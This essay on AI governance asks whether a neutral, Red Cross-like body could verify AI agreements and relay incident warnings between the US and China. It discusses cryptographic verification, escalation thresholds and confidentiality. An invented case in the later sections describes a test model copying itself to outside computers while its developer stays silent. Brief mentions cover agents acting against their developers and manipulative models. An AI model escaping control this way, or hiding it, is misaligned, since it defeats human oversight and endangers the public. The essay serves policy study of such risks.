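On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Mistrust and American accusations of AI theft stood in the way. The presidents' summit in Washington then ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted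 on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis*. A day later, however, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on the incident channel and on faster work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the new dialogue would meet by November.

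In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers the speech, also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If each government decides for itself what counts as a serious incident, it can stay silent about the ones that would embarrass it or reveal a new capability. The channel would still be useful for accidents that could look like an attack, because the government reporting the accident wants the other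 to know the truth.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his statement, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes no inspection of either side's weapons.

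Britain is trying to bring more countries in. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from a Foreign Office minister on 3 December, lists its plans. The prime minister wants an international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI and has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies. Before the G20 meets in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new technical standards for discussion. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, so Trump's opposition to global rules could block an agreement.

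## What the ICRC's record implies for a neutral AI safety body

The ICRC has not offered to inspect AI developers. In *The Shaping of International Rules on AI and AI Governance*, a speech he gave in China as head of the ICRC's East Asia delegation, Staehelin (2025) asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and keep humans in charge of military decisions, but he proposed no role for the ICRC in AI laboratories. A neutral AI safety body would therefore probably have to be new. Historians have documented the ICRC's cases well, but their implications for AI are mostly inferred, because no two rival states have yet admitted such a body.

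### What usually went with access

When captors let ICRC delegates in, four things were usually true: each side held people the other wanted back alive, the delegates saw little of military value, a treaty named the ICRC in advance, and the ICRC could not punish anyone. Most of these conditions have exceptions, which help show how much each one matters.

A treaty seems to matter least at the start, since ICRC delegates were visiting camps long before any treaty gave them the right. Treaty rights have been useful since then, for instance to the Israeli judges who overturned the ban on visits, but Russia has not opened its camps despite them. So the lack of an AI treaty is no reason to wait. A body could start by invitation, do something useful, and then ask states to write its role into law.

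It is harder to judge how much the ICRC's inability to punish has helped, because the ICRC has never had that power and its history offers no comparison. A commandant is probably more willing to admit a visitor who cannot punish him. States could also deny an AI body the power to punish, but its findings might still harm developers. News that a developer had lost control of a model could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a fall in the share price.

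Reciprocity carries over in a weaker form. AI rivals hold none of each other's people, and although each is exposed to the other's accidents, that exposure gives them little leverage. A government can retaliate against an enemy by cutting its prisoners' bread ration with almost no harm to itself, but it can't sensibly answer a rival's carelessness by being careless with its own AI. It can withhold information, though, so the closest match to the old exchange of prisoner lists is an exchange of warnings.

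*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls such a trade plausible if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to take part, since warnings would weaken its advantage.

The main problem is that visitors to an AI laboratory are more likely than visitors to a prison camp to see something useful to a rival. Captors tended to keep ICRC delegates out of places where they might have learned something useful to the enemy, as they did near the front in the First World War and as Hamas did with its hostages.

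### Showing enough without showing too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this problem is the main reason states so rarely agree to control arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that it threatens that state's security, and often no arrangement does both.

Harack, Trager and colleagues examine this trade-off between transparency and security for AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025. They expect it to be worst when the information is sensitive, when inspectors learn more than they need to, and when the rival's spies could not have obtained the information themselves. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly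 because inspectors might see companies' trade secrets.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about visits to data centres, where an inspector could check the layout, the chips and how they were connected. But counting the chips would not show whether they were training a forbidden model, because the same chips can run almost any computation. There are also millions of them, far too many for people to inspect often.

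The authors' solution is to let computers check the work without showing it to anyone:

1. The state under inspection records each computation as a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes exactly which data and code it used without revealing them.
2. It sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and jointly control, preferably in a third country.
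3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, run the other side's secret tests on them, and release only the results.

Each side might keep the right to wipe the neutral data centre's machines if it feared an attack. The 2025 paper says that nobody could yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but that about five years of serious effort could make it possible. It acknowledges that the neutral data centre has security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The data centre would also depend on cryptography, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest that a design meant to keep secrets for decades should not rely on one method.

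Daley is less optimistic, because better monitoring can also make spying easier. Someone who combined even narrow compliance reports with satellite images, power use and hiring data might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments and where its bottlenecks are. Future AI systems might infer still more from the stored reports. A state that feared this would share less, leaving more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement would then demand more access.

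Daley compares this with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

### Sorting the ICRC's functions

A neutral AI body would probably do best with tasks that reveal little in the first place. Nobody seems to have ranked the ICRC's functions by how well they would suit AI, so the ratings in this table are inferences:

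| Function | Closest precedent | Fit with AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of contacts | National bureaux that report prisoners to Geneva | Very good | Keeping it up to date |
| Relaying incident warnings | Lists of prisoners | Good | Few rules require anyone to report incidents |
| Good offices in a crisis | The handcuffing dispute of 1942 | Fair | A crisis may last hours |
| Confidential visits | Camp visits | Doubtful | Commercial and military secrets |
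| Checking compliance with limits | The ships bound for Cuba in 1962 | Poor | The rival has to learn the result |

A register of contacts is a tested list of people to call at any hour in each government and large AI company. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) describes a working model at the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. More than 1,000 registered users from over 150 countries can use the IAEA's system to exchange notices about nuclear emergencies and ask for help. Wallin and Reddie think an AI version would have to account for private companies, since they develop much of the technology.

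The same system could relay warnings. A notice can show a rival that an alarming event was an accident, and can alert other developers that their systems may have the same flaw. Notices seem to continue even when disputes end inspections. Wallin and Reddie note that after the New START nuclear treaty broke down, Russia pledged to keep announcing its missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Russia and Ukraine still exchange prisoners' names through Geneva, although Russia blocks most visits to prisoners.

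The United States and China have agreed to warn each other directly, so they may not need a neutral party to pass on warnings. Under its 2005 guidelines, the ICRC passes one government's complaints to its enemy only if the two have no other way to communicate. By the same logic, a neutral AI body would be useful when the direct line failed, for countries that had no such line, and for companies unwilling to report to a foreign government.

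A neutral AI safety body might have little to pass on. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 of the 105 entries on reporting serious AI incidents record that there is no rule. The largest AI powers have done more. California, New York and China all have reporting rules, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. But governments may hide what companies tell them. Harack and colleagues point to the Soviet Union's attempt to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret.

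The body could find some incidents without any government's help. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from open sources, suggests methods that include collecting transcripts in which users caught a model being manipulative or disobedient. But it concludes that such methods cannot replace access to information that companies do not publish.

*Good offices* means helping two sides settle a dispute without judging it. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan, and India called it an accident. If an AI system caused a similar incident, a body with technical staff could take one government's explanation to the other, with some supporting evidence. Switzerland and the ICRC had weeks to work on the handcuffing dispute, but an AI crisis might leave less time, so the procedures would have to be in place beforehand.

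Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that the two governments prepare them in a standing forum, where they would agree on definitions, share information routinely, settle how to give notice of an incident and review each incident afterwards. They think such forums last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The officials who discussed incident alerts in September 2026 kept the scope narrow by leaving chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

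Confidential visits carry over less well, partly because of secrets and partly because the people interviewed may be less willing to talk. A private interview works in a prison because the prisoner is not on the captor's side and usually wants help. An engineer at an AI company may believe in the project, own shares in the company or fear dismissal. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with something to hide could keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people it trusted. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a company may let outsiders in and allow them to publish unwelcome findings, but those reviews did not involve a rival government.

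### Why limits need an inspectorate

Suppose that states A and B agree not to train AI models above a certain size. A body with the ICRC's rules visits A, finds a forbidden training run and tells A in confidence. B, which has kept its promise, learns nothing. B would soon stop trusting the agreement, because the purpose of checking a limit is to tell each state whether it can safely comply.

The findings should probably be public as well. If B alone heard that A had cheated, other governments could dismiss the accusation as propaganda. An inspectorate could protect its methods but publish its conclusions and say how uncertain they are, as Daley proposes a trusted panel do for sensitive tests of monitoring technology.

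Its staff would need to understand the computations, since the chips reveal so little. They would also have to look for undeclared data centres, and proving that none exist is much harder than inspecting a known one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore combines challenge inspections with protection for whistleblowers, who could report confidentially or even anonymously. It would also require staff to guard the commercial and state secrets they learn.

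The same organisation should not also run the confidential visits. A developer might admit a near-accident to a visitor who would keep it confidential, but not to one whose colleagues were looking for violations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from American aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots can therefore report a mistake to an agency that does not regulate them.

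### Who is at risk when the visitors keep quiet

The difference between captives and the potential victims of AI matters more than any of this. A delegate who finds a beaten prisoner knows who he is and can consider how a complaint might harm him. Both silence and publicity affect mainly that prisoner and the others in the camp. A dangerous AI system may threaten people in every country, including people who never hear of it. Those people cannot tell the safety body's visitors what they would prefer, and silence about the danger mainly protects the developer.

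The best argument for confidentiality is that without it nobody would learn of the danger at all. A developer that expects exposure can keep visitors out or stop writing things down. If it trusts them, they may hear of a problem early enough to get it fixed, and can then use what they learned to advise other developers. Criminals could also learn from a public warning how to repeat the failure, and a rival state could learn how capable the model is. A body that loses access after one public warning might save fewer people than one that keeps quiet and returns every month.

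The best argument for a duty to warn is that the people at risk never agreed to trade their own safety for the body's future access. In October 1942, the ICRC's members protected their work for prisoners of war by keeping silent about other people, who were being murdered. An AI body could easily make the same choice, because it would meet regularly with developers but not with the public. Some AI accidents may also be impossible to reverse, in which case later visits would be worth little.

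The history weakens the case for confidentiality somewhat, since several governments kept admitting the ICRC's delegates after its findings became public. But Iran suspended the ICRC's work after the Gorgan report in 1984, so a body that makes its findings public does risk losing access. A duty to warn seems right when the harm could spread beyond the developer and people outside could act on the warning. Confidentiality seems right for most other findings, such as weak passwords, poor tests or an accident that the developer has fully contained.

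### A hidden loss of control

An invented case shows how the ICRC's rules would work. State A has a leading developer called Alder, and its rival, State B, has one called Birch. Both governments let a neutral body make confidential visits. On 1 March the body's staff find logs at Birch showing that, five weeks earlier, a model under test copied itself to rented computers outside the company. Birch's engineers shut down the copies they found but are not sure they found them all. The company has told nobody, including its own government.

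| Date | ICRC step | Who is told | Access likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Confidential representations | Birch's managers and the responsible ministry in B | None at first, though Birch's staff may say less |
| 16 March | Humanitarian mobilisation | A government close to B, in confidence | Birch, if B resents it |
| 30 March | Public declaration on the quality of the dialogue | Everyone, but only that B is not responding properly on a safety problem | Birch, probably |
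| 20 April | Public condemnation | Everyone, with the main facts | Birch, and perhaps Alder if A will not accept one-sided visits |

This is quick by the ICRC's standards. It waited a year after its last complete visit to an Iranian camp before appealing publicly in 1983.

On 2 March the visitors tell the company and the ministry together, because in Iraq some of the ICRC's warnings had not been passed beyond the units they concerned. The ministry may want silence even more than Birch does, because it does not want A to know.

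Two weeks later the body looks for someone who can influence B and will keep the secret. That rules out A, even if the missing copies are running on computers there. The firm that rented out the computers could shut them down, but the body could tell the firm only if it trusted it not to talk.

The declaration of 30 March may be the worst step, because it has to stay so general. It would alarm the public and send A's spies looking for the details, without giving anyone a way to find the copies.

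Condemnation may also lack a legal basis. The body would have to accuse B of breaking the law of war or another fundamental rule that protects people, and there may be no international rule against hiding a loss of control unless the agreement that created the body contained one.

A therefore gets its first proper warning about twelve weeks after the escape. The ICRC's steps suit abuse that lasts for months and that a commandant can stop at any time. They are much too slow for a model that may have spread further every week.

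### Thresholds fixed in advance

Public health has a faster rule, under which states must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI. Its framework calls for an international response, before anyone has proved harm, if a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights leave the developer's hands, or if the developer loses control of it. Such events leave little time to act, could do severe and irreversible harm, and may have effects that the developer cannot see.

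Most current law sets a later threshold. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 usually count an event as an incident only after it has caused harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

A neutral body could put the same three events into its agreement with each state before the first visit. The time limits here are only a suggestion:

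- The visitors tell the developer and its government on the day they find such an event. Both have 24 hours to correct the facts, but neither can veto the warning.
- Within 72 hours, the body warns its contacts in every member state and any company that could stop the danger from spreading. New York's law gives developers about the same time to report an incident.
- The warning explains what happened, how to recognise the danger and what to do. It leaves out the weights, the training methods and anything else the recipients do not need.
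- The public hears within 14 days, or at once if people can do something to protect themselves.

In the invented case, A would know by 4 March and the public by 15 March. B could hardly call the warning a betrayal, because it had agreed to the rule. The staff would also have less discretion, so pressuring them would achieve less. B might still expel the body, but the other states would already have the warning.

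This would not make up for the five weeks lost before the visit. As Daley writes of illegal training runs, a system that detects one only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Developers would therefore need their own duty to report, with visits to check whether they obeyed it.

Fixed thresholds can also fail because of how people define them. When Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents, an autonomous agent acting against its developer's intentions triggered only a lower-level alert. They excluded a case of military targeting because the framework follows existing exemptions for military AI, and those exemptions might cover the systems that rivals fear most. A strict rule may also tempt developers not to investigate odd behaviour, because they cannot report problems they have not found.

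### Staff, money, host state and courts

When the superpowers wanted the ICRC to inspect ships bound for Cuba, it had no trained team to send. An AI body would need engineers on call before a crisis, and their salaries would have to be closer to what AI companies pay than to what arms inspectors earn.

The ICRC's job cuts since 2023 show why a neutral AI safety body should not depend on a few governments' yearly budgets. Payments fixed for several years, with a cap on each funder's share, would reduce the risk of similar cuts.

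The host state may also interfere, as Switzerland did in 1942, so an AI body should keep its host's officials off its governing board. Harack and colleagues think that hosting a neutral data centre would give a country little power over the others, and that several centres in different countries would give each host even less.

Developers would want legal immunity for the visitors, for fear that the visitors' notes would be used in lawsuits. A rule like the one the Yugoslavia tribunal applied in the Simić case could protect the records of AI visits but not the warnings, which should be available to any court.

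### Would states refuse?

Washington and Beijing might well reject a body that could warn the world without their permission, since it would ask far more of them than the channel for AI incidents they have agreed on. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating their dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI. It considers even a crisis-management mechanism more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

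This objection is probably right about automatic warnings and about visits to the leading developers, at least for now. The country that is ahead has the most to hide, and both governments will want to keep their military projects closed. The objection is weaker against a register of contacts and a relay, which reveal little and would be useful even if only some countries and companies joined. Frédéric Ferrière's tracing of civilians in 1914 also began small and without formal authority.

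States named the ICRC in the 1929 treaty on prisoners of war, after the First World War, and gave it the right to visit prisoners in 1949, after the Second. If they treat AI the same way, they will accept automatic warnings only after a serious accident. A small body could have the contacts, definitions and trained staff ready by then.
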